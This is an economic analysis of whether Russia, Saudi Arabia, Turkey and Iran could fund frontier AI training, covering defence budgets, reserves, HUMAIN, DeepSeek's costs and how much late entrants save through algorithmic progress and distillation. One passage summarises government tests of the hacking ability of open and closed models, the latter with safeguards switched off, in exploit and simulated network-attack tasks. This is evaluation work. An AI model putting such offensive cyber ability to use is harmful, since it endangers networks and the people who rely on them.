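| Iran's | 63% | 216% | 540–680% | 1,350% |

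The 2024 column covers research only, so its shares are a little low. The 2026 column uses military spending for 2025. The 2027 column uses the new budgets, except for Iran, for which it reuses the 2025 figure. The Russian and Saudi shares for 2027 would be a sixth to a fifth lower under SIPRI's wider definition of military spending.

The $100 billion figure for 2027 is a guess from a range of about $70 billion to $150 billion. At the low end, a year of computing would cost 34% of Russia's military budget, 100% of Saudi Arabia's and 157% of Turkey's. At the high end, it would cost 74% of Russia's and more than twice Saudi Arabia's. Anywhere in this range, Russia's military budget would more than cover the cost, while Turkey's and Iran's would fall short. The uncertainty matters much only for Saudi Arabia, whose budget would roughly match the cost at the low end.

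### Why the gap keeps widening

The leading developers' spending on computing has grown three- to fourfold a year. After inflation, Turkey's military spending grew by 7.2% in 2025, Russia's by 5.9% and Saudi Arabia's by 1.4%, while Iran's shrank by 5.6%. Iran's government raised its military budget in rials, but annual inflation of 42% more than cancelled the increase.

Even over a longer period, these military budgets grew slowly compared with the spending of a developer that triples its spending every year, and so doubles it in under eight months. Russia and Turkey both nearly doubled their military spending between 2016 and 2025, though Russia's rose that much only because of a major war. Over the same period, Saudi Arabia's spending grew by 12% and Iran's fell slightly.

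A simple formula gives the effect on a state that wants to keep pace:

share after t years = share today × (growth of computing costs ÷ growth of the budget)^t

Both growth rates are yearly multiples, so a budget growing by 7% counts as 1.07. If computing costs triple each year, they become 2.8 times as large as a share of Turkey's military budget and almost three times as large as a share of Saudi Arabia's. Budget growth makes hardly any difference. If a state doubled its military spending overnight, the share would return to its earlier level within eight months, or in about 16 months if the developers' costs grew only 1.7-fold a year.

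Governments can sometimes raise one part of a budget at this speed. According to Şencan, Turkey's 2027 proposal more than triples the defence ministry's allocations for weapons and ammunition, an increase of 229%. Part of that increase is inflation, and the allocations are one line in a much larger budget. A state that wanted to keep pace with frontier training costs would need a similar increase every year, and after two or three years that line would be larger than the rest of the budget.

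In 2024, Russia could have matched OpenAI's spending on research computing with 3% of its military spending. Its military budget rises by 3.6 trillion roubles between 2025 and 2027, or about $43 billion, which is roughly the cost of a year of frontier computing at 2026 rates. By 2027, that increase will cover less than half of a leading developer's annual spending on computing. The government is raising taxes to fund its budget and, according to The New Voice of Ukraine's *Russian Duma approves 2027–29 budget with record military spending* (2026), cutting most civilian sectors. If computing costs kept tripling each year and Russia's military spending kept growing at its 2025 rate, a year of computing would cost more than the whole Russian military in 2028. If computing costs grew 1.7-fold a year instead, that would happen in 2030.

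Saudi Arabia reaches the same point in 2027 or 2028. It plans to increase military spending by $2.4 billion in 2027, more than enough for one run of the reference size. A leading developer's computing bill will probably rise by at least $20 billion that year. Xinhua reports that the Saudi government expects its economy to grow by 10% in 2027, which is fast for a country but far slower than this market is growing.

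Turkey has the fastest-growing military budget of the four, and the extra $10–15 billion it plans to spend in 2027 compared with 2025 would be enough to buy the reference cluster. Even so, a leading developer's annual computing costs overtook Turkey's entire military budget at some point between 2025 and 2026.

Iran fell behind a year or so earlier, and it is the only one of the four for which a single run is becoming a serious burden. A frontier run would have cost about 6% of its official military spending in 2024 and would cost 19% now. If both trends continue, the share will be close to half in 2027.

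## How much a state could redirect

Governments have already committed most of their defence budgets to salaries, pensions and signed arms contracts, and Russia and Iran also have wars to fund. A training run costing 5% of the budget may therefore be much harder to fund than that share suggests.

Suppose a defence ministry could free 5% of its budget in one year by delaying purchases and cancelling exercises. At 2025 spending, that would give Russia $9.5 billion, Saudi Arabia $4.2 billion, Turkey $1.5 billion and Iran $0.4 billion. Russia could almost buy the reference cluster. Saudi Arabia could pay for three runs at $1.4 billion each and Turkey for one, while Iran could not pay for any. The 5% is an assumption, and a country at war may have less to spare. A government that wants more has to raise taxes, borrow or draw on its savings.

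### Deficits, reserves and wealth funds

All four governments spent more than they earned in 2025, so none has spare revenue. They all have savings in foreign reserves, the currency and gold that central banks hold to pay for imports and support the exchange rate. Some also have savings in a sovereign wealth fund, which invests public money. The amounts below are rounded estimates for 2025, and the 2026 war has probably changed some of them a good deal, especially Iran's.

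| | Budget deficit | Foreign reserves | Usable part of the reserves | Wealth fund |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Russia | $67 billion | $750 billion | about $450 billion, mostly gold | $170 billion, of which about $50 billion is liquid |
| Saudi Arabia | $70 billion | $450 billion | nearly all, but they support the currency | $900 billion, mostly hard to sell |
| Turkey | $45 billion | $190 billion | under $80 billion after the central bank's debts | stakes in state companies |
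| Iran | perhaps 5% of output | perhaps $100 billion | $20–35 billion | $150 billion on paper, mostly lent out |

Western governments froze about $300 billion of Russia's reserves in 2022. The rest is mainly yuan and gold stored in Russia. The liquid part of Russia's wealth fund, which overlaps with these reserves, is worth $50 billion, less than one year's deficit. A cluster of Chinese chips would cost $13 billion to $25 billion, a quarter to a half of the fund's liquid assets. Russia could afford that once, but the government keeps the fund for years when oil income falls short. Oil and gas brought the federal budget about $100 billion in 2025, roughly a quarter less than the year before.

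Saudi Arabia has the most room to redirect money. The reference cluster would cost about 2% of its reserves, and a year of a leading developer's computing at 2026 rates would cost 9–11%. But the riyal is pegged to the dollar, and the central bank needs large reserves to keep the peg credible. At the 2027 guess of $100 billion, a year of computing would use more than a fifth of those reserves.

The kingdom's Public Investment Fund (PIF) holds about $900 billion, but most of that is in Saudi companies and construction projects, which the fund could not sell quickly without large losses. An adviser at the consultancy Alvarez & Marsal says the PIF has been explicit that its companies must draw less on the state (Hancock, 2026, *Saudi AI giant races to fund data center expansion*). Oil earned the government about $160 billion in 2025, which was not enough to balance the budget.

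Turkey imports most of its energy and has no oil income to draw on. Its central bank owes much of its foreign currency to commercial banks and other lenders. Turkey's wealth fund manages stakes in banks, an airline and other state companies, so the government could raise money from it only by selling those stakes or borrowing against them.

Iran exported perhaps $40–45 billion of oil in 2025, nearly all to China. Sanctions make it hard to bring the money home, and Iran spends much of it on Chinese goods. These limits would matter less if Iran wanted to buy Chinese chips, but a cluster of them would still cost between a third and more than half of a year's oil exports. Iran also uses that money to buy food, medicine and machine parts.

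### The Manhattan and Apollo yardstick

Savings set an outer limit, but governments rarely spend close to that much on one project. Two American programmes give an idea of what a state will spend on a technical goal it considers vital. The Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, cost about $0.94 billion in 1944, its most expensive year, when US output was about $224 billion. Spending on the Apollo programme, which landed people on the Moon, peaked at about $3 billion in 1966, when US output was about $815 billion. In each peak year, the programme cost roughly 0.4% of national output.

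| | 0.4% of output | Time to pay for the $10 billion cluster | Time to pay for a $38 billion site | A year of research computing, as a share of output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Russia | $10 billion | 1 year | 4 years | 1.0–1.2% |
| Turkey | $6.4 billion | 19 months | 6 years | 1.6–1.9% |
| Saudi Arabia | $5.2 billion | 23 months | 7 years | 1.9–2.3% |
| Iran | $1.4 billion | 7 years | 27 years | 7–9% |

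An effort as intense as the Manhattan Project would let Russia, Turkey or Saudi Arabia buy the reference cluster within two years. Iran could pay for one run a year and nothing else. None of them could keep pace with a leading developer, whose research computing costs $25–30 billion a year, the figure used in the last column. Even for Russia, that is at least two and a half times the annual budget of such an effort.

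Using peak-year spending also overstates how much a state could redirect. The Manhattan Project cost about $2.2 billion over five years, or roughly 1% of one year's US output. The same share would give Russia $25 billion and Turkey $16 billion for a whole programme, too little for either to finish a one-gigawatt site.

A threatened government can redirect well over 0.4% of output, the Manhattan Project's share. Russia's military spending is now about 7.5% of its output, roughly double the share before 2022, and that increase, made within a few years, is almost ten times the Manhattan share. If the Kremlin saw AI as equally urgent, it could in principle find the money for a leading developer's research computing in 2026. But most of the extra military money went to Russian soldiers and factories and was paid in roubles, whereas advanced chips would have to be imported and paid for in foreign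 currency.

Spending on the American programmes was also mostly domestic. The Manhattan Project imported much of its uranium ore from the Belgian Congo, but the ore was a small part of the cost. Most of the money went to American builders, engineers and manufacturers, who spent it at home and paid tax on it. The government competed with other buyers for labour and steel, but it did not need to earn foreign currency first.

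Servers and network equipment make up $26 billion of the $38 billion cost of a data centre, and all four states would have to import nearly all of this equipment. The reference cluster would add about $7 billion to a country's imports. Turkey's current-account deficit, the gap between what it earns from abroad and what it pays out, was about $25 billion in 2025. One cluster would widen the deficit by more than a quarter, and a year of research computing rented from abroad would at least double it. Turkey's 0.4% of output is therefore worth less than the table suggests, since the central bank would have to supply most of it in dollars. Saudi Arabia earns dollars from oil, so the yardstick fits Saudi Arabia best of the four.

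### HUMAIN, from announcement to hardware

Saudi Arabia is also the only one of the four that has started spending on anything like this scale. The PIF founded HUMAIN in May 2025 to build data centres, cloud services and AI models. The money behind it ranges from broad plans to signed loans:

| | Amount | Status |
|---|---|---|
| HUMAIN's overall investment plan | more than $100 billion | announced |
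| The PIF's allocation to AI ventures, including HUMAIN | more than $40 billion | allocated |
| A new fund for Saudi data centres | $2.5 billion | HUMAIN is looking for investors |
| Aramco's purchase of 49% of HUMAIN | about $2.6 billion in cash | completed, payable during 2026 |
| Two loans from the state's National Infrastructure Fund | up to $0.67 billion | signed in November 2026 |

The first row comes from Woodward and Rogoyski, the second from the OECD's policy database and the third from Hancock. Abdel Azim (2026), in *Saudi Aramco acquires 49% of HUMAIN with $2.6 billion cash injection*, adds that Aramco will also contribute computing and other digital assets. The last two rows total about $3.3 billion, a third of the price of the reference cluster and about 3% of the overall plan. Actual spending is higher, because this total excludes whatever the PIF has already paid in.

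According to Nexithon Technologies' *Saudi Arabia Finances the Grid Before the GPUs* (2026), one of the two loans provides up to $293 million for chips that will use about 25 megawatts, a tenth of the power of the reference cluster. At Epoch AI's standard price, servers and network for 25 megawatts would cost $650 million, so the loan probably covers less than half of the hardware. The other loan provides up to $373 million for substations and power lines that could eventually serve a gigawatt. Together, the loans turn just over half of the financing in a non-binding January agreement into binding contracts.

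HUMAIN's targets are much larger and keep changing. Hancock reports a plan for 1.9 gigawatts by 2030 and more than 6 gigawatts by 2034, while Abdel Azim gives 3 gigawatts by 2030. At $38 billion per gigawatt of IT power, meeting the two 2030 targets would cost $72 billion and $114 billion respectively. Even the smaller would take about $18 billion a year from 2027 to 2030, more than three times the Manhattan share of Saudi output.

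HUMAIN has announced far more chips than it has installed. In November 2025 it presented a three-year plan for up to 600,000 Nvidia GPUs in Saudi Arabia and the United States. Middle East AI News' *HUMAIN launches NVIDIA AI cloud* describes the cluster now running work for the Saudi commerce ministry as a small fraction of that commitment. AMD chips are also serving customers in the kingdom, and Evertiq's *AMD Instinct AI infrastructure goes live in Saudi Arabia* (2026) reports plans for up to 250 megawatts more from 2027, which would match the power of the reference cluster. A third group of chips, 1,024 Qualcomm accelerators, is for running models rather than training them.

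The next Nvidia order is more definite. EconoTimes' *HUMAIN Plans Up to 84 Megawatts of AI Capacity With NVIDIA* (2026) describes a first phase of about 6,000 B300s, due to start arriving at the end of 2026. These are equivalent to roughly 15,000 H100s, or 5% of the reference cluster. A second phase of about 21,000 newer chips should follow in mid-2027, if HUMAIN and its partners reach final agreements. An unnamed American customer would get 50 of the 84 megawatts, leaving 34 for HUMAIN's own cloud service.

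HUMAIN's models are more modest than its building plans. Its main model is ALLaM, an Arabic language model that also powers a consumer chatbot. Consensus Drift's *Open Weights and Sovereign AI* lists ALLaM among the national models built on Llama, Meta's open-weight family. Adapting an existing model costs a tiny fraction of what a frontier run does. HUMAIN is so far mainly a data-centre company, and Aramco's Metabrain remains the larger Saudi training effort.

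### Russia, Turkey and Iran

Most of Russia's AI spending goes through the state-controlled bank Sberbank, which develops the GigaChat models, and the internet company Yandex. The first phase of the federal AI project, from 2021 to 2024, had a budget of roughly 30 billion roubles (about $400 million), less than a third of the cost of one reference run.

Sberbank's and Yandex's spending on AI is hard to separate from the rest of their technology budgets, but their earnings set an upper limit. Sberbank made a profit of about $20 billion in 2025. Yandex earned about $3.4 billion before interest, tax and depreciation. If both companies had put all of that into AI, they would still have spent slightly less than OpenAI or Anthropic now spends on research computing. In practice, Sberbank pays about half its profit to shareholders. The largest shareholder is the Russian state, which needs the money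 for its budget.

Turkey's programme is smaller and more specialised. It includes state funding for models in industries such as health and finance, according to CNAS's *Sovereign AI's Second Wave Is Coming Into View* (2026). Iran unveiled a prototype of a national AI platform in March 2025, and its officials have mentioned sums in the low hundreds of millions of dollars at most. Sanctions, inflation and war make it doubtful that Iranian researchers have received all of that money.

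These amounts are typical for states outside the United States and China. The Sovereign AI Index, compiled by the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, tracks government-backed AI projects everywhere except in those two countries. By mid-2026 it covered about 185 projects in 67 countries. CNAS's *The Rise of Sovereign AI* reports that the ten largest spenders account for about 90% of the disclosed investment, and the United Arab Emirates and Japan alone for nearly two-thirds. Below the top tier, a country's total rarely exceeds a few hundred million dollars. Even these totals overstate what states have spent, because they include signed contracts and announced plans.

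In one of the more ambitious projects in the index, a South Korean consortium led by SK Telecom trained a model called A.X K1 from scratch, with government support. Pre-training used at most 1,536 Nvidia H200s, which do arithmetic at the same speed as H100s, for about 73 days. That is under 2.7 million chip-hours, worth about $5 million at $2 an hour. The reference run needs about 260 times as many chip-hours. South Korea is richer per person than any of the four states and has a strong chip industry, so its choice to start this small is some evidence of how much governments think is worth spending. CNAS finds that all the national models trained from scratch lag far behind the frontier, though some do well at narrow tasks such as translating confidential documents.

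### Who could pay for the next generations

Belfield looked at the same problem from the other end in 2024, asking which kinds of funder could carry frontier training as costs rose. The paper sorts models into generations named after OpenAI's GPT series, each about ten times as expensive as the last:

| Generation | Size of the run, in FLOP | Expected date | Cost of the run | Cost of the cluster |
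|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 2×10^25 | 2022 | $10–100 million | $0.1–1 billion |
| "GPT-5" | 10^26 to 10^27 | 2025 | $0.1–1 billion | $1–10 billion |
| "GPT-6" | 10^27 to 10^28 | 2028 | $1–10 billion | $10–100 billion |
| "GPT-7" | 2×10^29 | 2030 | $10–100 billion | $0.1–1 trillion |
| "GPT-8" | 9×10^29 | after 2030 | $0.1–1 trillion | over $1 trillion |

Belfield's cost estimates have held up well. A run of 10^27 FLOP falls on the border between the second and third rows, as do its $1.4 billion price and the $10 billion cluster. Belfield expected a "GPT-6" cluster to have a million H100s and use a gigawatt. SpaceXAI's Colossus 2, with the equivalent of almost 1.5 million H100s at about $47 billion, falls in the right band. But each band spans a factor of ten, so only a badly wrong estimate would fall outside its band. Developers seem to have reached 10^27 FLOP about two years earlier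 than Belfield predicted. The row names don't reliably match real products, since OpenAI's GPT-5 used less computation than the "GPT-5" row assumes.

Belfield's argument gives rough limits on who could fund each generation, though it does not assign each one to a type of funder. By 2024, academic groups and start-ups had already dropped out unless they had a partner among the largest technology companies. Even for those companies, a cluster costing hundreds of billions of dollars would mean "betting the company", and one costing a trillion would probably need a state. The paper compares its proposed joint project with the F-35 fighter, whose partner countries divided a cost of about $400 billion. (Belfield calls that the initial research cost, but it is closer to the price of developing and buying the whole American fleet.) In a ranking by feasibility, private projects came first, national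 ones second and allied ones last.

"National" here means the United States. The four states would drop out about one model generation earlier. A "GPT-6" cluster at the middle of its range, about $40 billion, equals four years of a Manhattan-scale effort in Russia and nearly eight in Saudi Arabia. Even if all four spent 0.4% of output on one joint project, they would have about $23 billion a year, a little less than one leading developer spends on research computing. Such a project also seems very unlikely, since Iran and Saudi Arabia would have to share a data centre.

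### What private lenders pay for

Private investors have so far been willing to spend more than Belfield's limits suggest. Epoch AI's study of Anthropic's financing shows how a company can borrow to pay for hardware that costs several times its revenue. Anthropic had less than $9 billion in annualised revenue when it announced its $50 billion infrastructure plan in November 2025. The plan is backed by nearly $50 billion of debt, slightly more than the Turkish government's whole deficit for 2025.

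Anthropic did not borrow most of this itself. Investors committed $34.5 billion to a separate company that buys Google's chips, leases them to Anthropic for five years, and uses the lease payments to repay the loan. Broadcom, which helps make the chips, has promised to cover most of the losses on $30 billion of the debt if Anthropic stops paying. Investors accepted 5.75% interest on most of this protected debt but asked for 8.5% on the $4.5 billion without protection. Another $15.2 billion pays for five data centres, for which Google offers similar support.

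A state could copy parts of this arrangement, and a higher interest rate would add little to the cost. Repaying a $10 billion loan over five years costs about $2.4 billion a year at 5.75% and $2.5 billion at 8.5%. The main difficulty would be reassuring lenders, who were confident in this case because the customer's revenue was growing fast and two rich suppliers wanted the sale. A national laboratory without customers offers neither assurance, so lenders would rely on taxpayers for repayment, and the loan would count as ordinary government debt.

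In June 2026 Epoch AI projected that capital spending at Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle would exceed the cash from their operations in the third quarter. The companies would then need more outside money, and states that wanted to borrow to buy chips would compete with them for the same lenders.

HUMAIN is already trying to attract that money. It wants to list its shares in Riyadh and New York by 2029, and it plans a venture fund that will invest only in companies that agree to use Saudi data centres or hire staff in the country. An analyst Hancock quotes thinks American investors would also help it keep access to American chips. All of this favours capacity HUMAIN can rent out. The 50 megawatts for the American customer are probably the easiest part of its new Nvidia order to finance, but HUMAIN will not be able to train its own models on them.

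## What a late entrant can skip

The costs above are for a state that wants to match the best current models. A state that will settle for last year's best can pay much less, because other people have already done the expensive exploratory work and shown that the goal can be reached. It can use published methods and newer chips that do more computation per dollar. It can also download an open-weight model and continue its training, or train its own model on text generated by a better one, which developers loosely call distillation.

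That knowledge is more useful than it sounds. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) gives the example of AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins. Within seven months, a small academic team built a rival from little more than a high-level description. It scored about 80 on a measure where AlphaFold 2 scored 90, and used perhaps half as much computation. Similarly, several other developers had reasoning models within months of September 2024, when OpenAI previewed o1, the first language model trained to reason at length.

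### The price of last year's model

Three yearly growth rates set the price of a follower's final run:

cost of matching the frontier of L years ago = cost of a frontier run today ÷ (frontier growth × algorithmic gain × hardware gain)^L

Frontier growth is the rate at which the leading training run gets more expensive. The algorithmic gain is the fall in the computation needed to reach a given level of ability, and the hardware gain is the rise in computation per dollar.

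If better algorithms halve the computation needed for a given ability every eight months, a 2.8-fold gain each year, and chips provide 30% more computation per dollar each year, the cost of that ability falls about 3.7-fold a year. If frontier runs also become 3.5 times as expensive each year and today's costs $1.4 billion, last year's cost $400 million. Repeating last year's run now would cost about $109 million, a thirteenth of the cost of today's. Repeating the run from two years ago would cost about $8.5 million.

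Only the factor of 3.7 is a saving on what the leader paid. The rest of the thirteenfold difference exists because last year's run was smaller. A growth rate of 3.5 is also at the top of the range of 2 to 3.5 that Woodward and Rogoyski give for the cost of the leading edge. At the 2.4-fold growth that Cottier and colleagues measured for single runs, the two prices become $159 million and $18 million.

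The hardware gain is doubtful for now because H100 rents rose in 2026. Without it, and with 3.5-fold growth, a follower one year behind pays $141 million. These differences matter little to a defence ministry, since even $159 million is about 0.5% of Turkey's military spending and 2% of Iran's. The follower's cost depends far more on the algorithmic gain, for which estimates differ by a factor of almost forty.

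### How fast algorithms improve

The eight-month halving time comes from a 2024 study by Epoch AI and others, which covered only pre-training. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* compares it with two similar figures, a guess of fourfold a year by Anthropic's Dario Amodei and a calculation of about threefold a year from the falling prices of open models. Newer estimates vary much more, and *The Closing Window* (2026) gives a range of 3-fold to 60-fold a year.

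Much of the disagreement is about what to count. *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress* (Gundlach) keeps training data and model size fixed and finds a gain of only 1.6-fold a year. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) pools four estimates, giving most weight to the computation needed to run a model, and gets 2.5-fold, with a range from 1.5 to 7.5. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) puts models on a common scale of ability, which captures some of the gains from post-training, and its main estimate is sixfold.

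The highest figures come from measuring catch-up directly. In *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit concerned with the dangers of advanced AI, tracked the smallest amount of computation used so far to reach each level of ability. The median decline was 16-fold a year, and a weighted average was about 60-fold. The trend line for each level rests on a handful of models, and one implies a 30,000-fold gain a year, so the average deserves little trust.

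Epoch AI's best guess is now a tenfold gain a year, with an 80% chance that the true figure is between 2-fold and 50-fold. It suspects that much of the gain comes from better data. In an early distillation experiment, DistilBERT kept 97% of its teacher model's ability with 3% of the computation. Gundlach's figure is probably too low for a late entrant, which can use better data and distillation as well as better algorithms. The higher figures probably overstate the gain, because newer models are more closely tuned to the benchmarks.

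| Algorithmic gain per year | Source | One year behind | Two years behind |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.6-fold | Gundlach | $190 million | $26 million |
| 2.8-fold | the 2024 study | $109 million | $8.5 million |
| 10-fold | Epoch AI's best guess | $31 million | $0.7 million |
| 60-fold | MIRI's weighted average | $5 million | $19,000 |

All rows assume 3.5-fold frontier growth and a 30% hardware gain. Nobody is likely to match the best model of December 2024 for $19,000, because a 60-fold rate more likely reflects rapid progress just after a breakthrough than a pace that lasts for two years.

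The Chinese record suggests that $8.5 million is about right, or even a little high. The best model of December 2024 was o1, with 142.7 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index. Alibaba's Qwen3-235B passed it seven months later with 145.8. Epoch AI estimates that training Qwen3-235B took 4.8×10^24 FLOP, which would cost about $7 million at the reference run's price per FLOP.

How much computation a late entrant saves depends on which leader it is compared with. Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, released in January 2026, used about 5.8×10^24 FLOP and scored within two points of both GPT-5 and Grok 4, which were about six months older. It needed an eleventh as much computation as GPT-5 and less than an eightieth as much as Grok 4, mostly because Grok 4 used so much.

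Some of the gains are also unavailable to small developers. The experiments in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) compared the Transformer, the design behind today's language models, with the older designs it replaced, and found that the advantage of the newer methods grew with the size of the run. In a run of 10^16 FLOP, a decade of algorithmic progress may have brought only a 20-fold gain, less than the 32-fold gain in chips from Moore's law. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) infers that better algorithms may bring little until a developer has enough computation to exploit them. This is a serious problem for a university, but a state spending $109 million would run at almost 10^26 FLOP and should get most of the benefit. The experiments stopped at 10^18 FLOP, however, so any estimate for larger runs is an extrapolation.

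### What DeepSeek paid

The best-known low-cost late entrant is DeepSeek, which grew out of the hedge fund High-Flyer. At the end of 2024 it released V3, an open-weight model close to the best of the time, and in January 2025 it released R1, a reasoning model built on V3. News reports compared V3's $5.6 million training cost with the hundreds of millions that American companies were spending.

The figure is the result of a multiplication. According to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), the run took 2.788 million hours on H800s, and DeepSeek priced each hour at an assumed rent of $2:

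| Stage of V3's training | Chip-hours | Cost at $2 an hour |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-training on 14.8 trillion tokens (word fragments) | 2,664,000 | $5.328 million |
| Extending the length of text it can handle | 119,000 | $0.238 million |
| Post-training | 5,000 | $0.010 million |

The chip-hours DeepSeek reported for V3 are believable. *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) estimates from the model's size and data that training needed about 2.9×10^24 FLOP and 2.5 million chip-hours, within about 10% of the reported figure. That implies a utilisation of about 30%, which is ordinary. V3 was cheap to train mainly because it uses only 37 billion of its 671 billion weights for each token. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) points out that Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, which uses all its weights for every token, took 30.8 million hours on better chips and got similar or worse results. At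 $2 an hour, that training would cost about $62 million.

DeepSeek's report states that the $5.6 million excludes earlier research and experiments on architectures, algorithms and data. The figure also excludes salaries and the purchase of the machines. DeepSeek trained V3 on 2,048 chips. At the $33,000 per H100-equivalent used for the reference cluster, such a system would cost $68 million including its share of the data centre, twelve times the price of the run. DeepSeek also had far more chips than that. A widely quoted outside estimate from January 2025 was that DeepSeek and High-Flyer had access to about 50,000 chips of the H100's generation, in servers worth around $1.6 billion. If that is roughly right, the V3 run used about 4% of the hardware for less than two months.

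In September 2025, DeepSeek reported in *Nature* that turning V3 into the reasoning model R1 cost $294,000, using 512 H800s. The company also acknowledged using older Nvidia A100s for preliminary experiments. The $294,000 covers only the last stage, so R1's full cost also includes V3's $5.6 million and everything V3's figure omitted. Epoch AI estimates that R1 took 4×10^24 FLOP in total, compared with a speculative 4×10^25 for o1.

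DeepSeek released V4 in April 2026. Tom's Hardware reported that the company put the model three to six months behind the leading closed models. Fortune (2026) reported that DeepSeek had trained V4 on Huawei's Ascend chips, which is hard to reconcile with DeepSeek's later plan to use new Huawei chips only for answering users. DeepSeek's chief executive said that money had not been a problem and that "bans on shipments of advanced chips are the problem".

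### Starting from someone else's weights

A state does not have to train from scratch as DeepSeek did. *Buy versus Build an LLM* (2026), a guide for governments, lists the chip-hours behind several public models. Priced at $2 an hour, they show how little adaptation costs:

| Project | Work done | Chip-hours | Approximate cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-SEA-LION 70B, Singapore | further training of Meta's model on 200 billion tokens | 76,000 | $0.15 million |
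| MiniMax-M1, China | reinforcement learning on an existing model | 258,000 | $0.5 million |
| gpt-oss-120b, OpenAI | a complete open-weight model | 2.1 million | $4 million |
| Apertus 70B, Switzerland | a complete open-weight model | 6 million | $12 million |

A state that adapts a model in this way can fit it to its own language and documents and gain some control over its behaviour. Adaptation rarely adds much general ability, so the quality of the result depends on the models others publish.

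Moonshot released Kimi K3, an open model with 2.8 trillion weights, in July 2026. Mistral Large 4 and Amazon's Ergo followed later in the year, giving governments a French and an American alternative to the Chinese models. Open models lag closed ones by four months on average, but by more in some fields. In September, Epoch AI found a lag of about seven months in visual and spatial reasoning, using a test based on assembling IKEA furniture.

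Woodward and Rogoyski report that British and American government institutes tested Kimi K3's hacking skills, which would matter to a defence ministry. Given 41 recent flaws in the software that runs web pages in the Chrome browser, K3 never ran code of its own choosing, the most serious outcome. The best closed models did so about 20 times. In a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, K3 reached step 17 on average and finished once in ten attempts, while the leading American models averaged 28.5 steps and the strongest finished six or seven times. The testers had switched off the closed models' safeguards, so an ordinary customer would have seen a smaller difference.

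Russia and Iran cannot easily use American models, so Chinese open-weight models are also their obvious teacher models for distillation. A state can run these models on its own machines and generate as much training text as it likes, and no foreign company can cut it off. Epoch AI calculates that passing R1's reasoning skills to smaller models took only about 4 billion tokens.

The supply of open-weight models may not last. Alibaba keeps its best models closed, and Meta, which once championed open weights, has moved away from them. If the supply ended, a state would keep the models it had already downloaded but would have to make further improvements itself.

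### Whether followers really skip the experiments

The $109 million for last year's model covers only the final run. If followers can learn from leaders which ideas work, they should need fewer experiments, so final runs should take up a larger share of their R&D compute. Denain and Wu checked this prediction against their figures for OpenAI, MiniMax and Z.ai.

MiniMax fits, since its share was more than twice OpenAI's. A plausible reason is that it trained on the output of Anthropic's Claude models; Anthropic has accused it of extracting more than 13 million exchanges to do so. But MiniMax's case is fragile, because it depends on the Hailuo video models. Z.ai does not fit, because its share was close to OpenAI's. The evidence covers only three companies, and Denain and Wu call it inconclusive.

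The larger saving is in total spending, which the shares also don't show. Z.ai spent a twenty-third as much on R&D compute as OpenAI, and MiniMax a thirty-fifth. Z.ai split its spending between experiments and final runs in a similar way to OpenAI, but spent far less on each. It still produced a model less than a year behind. GLM-4.7, which Z.ai released in December 2025, scored 144.6 on the Epoch index, about what Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro had scored in March.

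A more realistic estimate of the cost of staying one year behind the frontier includes all R&D compute. If the final run costs $109 million and takes 12.3% to 22.6% of R&D compute, as at Z.ai and MiniMax, the total is $480 million to $890 million. Z.ai's total costs, including staff, were about $620 million a year in early 2025, so this range is plausible. It equals roughly 2–3% of Turkey's military spending and 6–12% of Iran's. These estimates are based on experienced companies, and a new national team would waste more.

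### Why the discount shrinks near the front

The discount applies to abilities that another developer already has, so it shrinks as a state aims closer to the frontier. In the worked example, the final run costs $109 million for a state twelve months behind the frontier, $390 million at six months, $740 million at three and $1.4 billion at the frontier itself. Kimi K2.5 shows that a skilled follower can do better than this on benchmarks. But research costs also rise closer to the frontier, because a developer there has to run the failed experiments itself. At the leaders' scale, this research requires $25–30 billion a year in computing.

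Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, found the same divide in data on 809 models released between 2022 and early 2025. They used a regression to separate the effect of computation from the effects of shared progress and each company's own methods. Efficiency mattered a great deal below the frontier, where the computation major developers needed for a modest score on a test of general knowledge and reasoning fell 50-fold. At the frontier, computation accounted for 80–90% of performance.

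That percentage is uncertain because it rests on an outside guess that GPT-4.5 used about 4×10^27 FLOP, more than ten times what its estimated cost implies. Mertens and colleagues repeated the analysis without such guesses and still found that computation dominated. They also left out reasoning models, so their result is good evidence about models from 2023 and 2024 but weaker evidence about those from 2026.

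*Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023) gives a more general reason to expect followers to stay behind. A better algorithm lets more people afford an existing ability, but it also lets the biggest spenders reach a higher one with the same money. If Turkey and OpenAI both become three times as efficient, OpenAI keeps its full lead in computation.

Distillation helps the follower more than the leader, so it is the best hope of narrowing the gap. Epoch AI guesses that it can make up for having several times less computing power, but probably not ten times less. A state spending $1 billion a year on computing would have about a fortieth of what a leading developer has. Leading developers can also prevent others from distilling their strongest models by not letting them query those models.

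Measured lags make followers look closer than they are. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01) distinguishes the backward-looking gap, which is the time since the leader had the follower's present ability, from the forward-looking gap, which is the time the follower will need to reach the leader's present ability. Published lags nearly always measure the backward-looking gap. In June 2026, *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) found that Z.ai's GLM-5.2 had matched a closed model only 3.4 months older. GLM-5.2 scored 51 on the Artificial Analysis index, but the best closed model already scored 60.

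*Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) models a follower that advances through its own research and also copies a fixed fraction of the gap each month. A simplified version is:

monthly change in the gap = leader's progress − follower's own progress − copying rate × gap

A follower gains a lot by copying when the gap is wide and less as it narrows, so the gap settles where copying just offsets the leader's advantage in research. The Epoch index allows a rough estimate. The frontier has been rising by 14 points a year, or about 1.2 a month, and the best open-weight models were 8 points behind in the first part of 2026. A follower with no research of its own would hold that position by copying about 15% of the gap each month. If the leader then stopped improving, the follower, copying at the same rate, would still need 14 months to get within one point. Doing its own research, which a late entrant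 hopes to skip, would shorten the wait.

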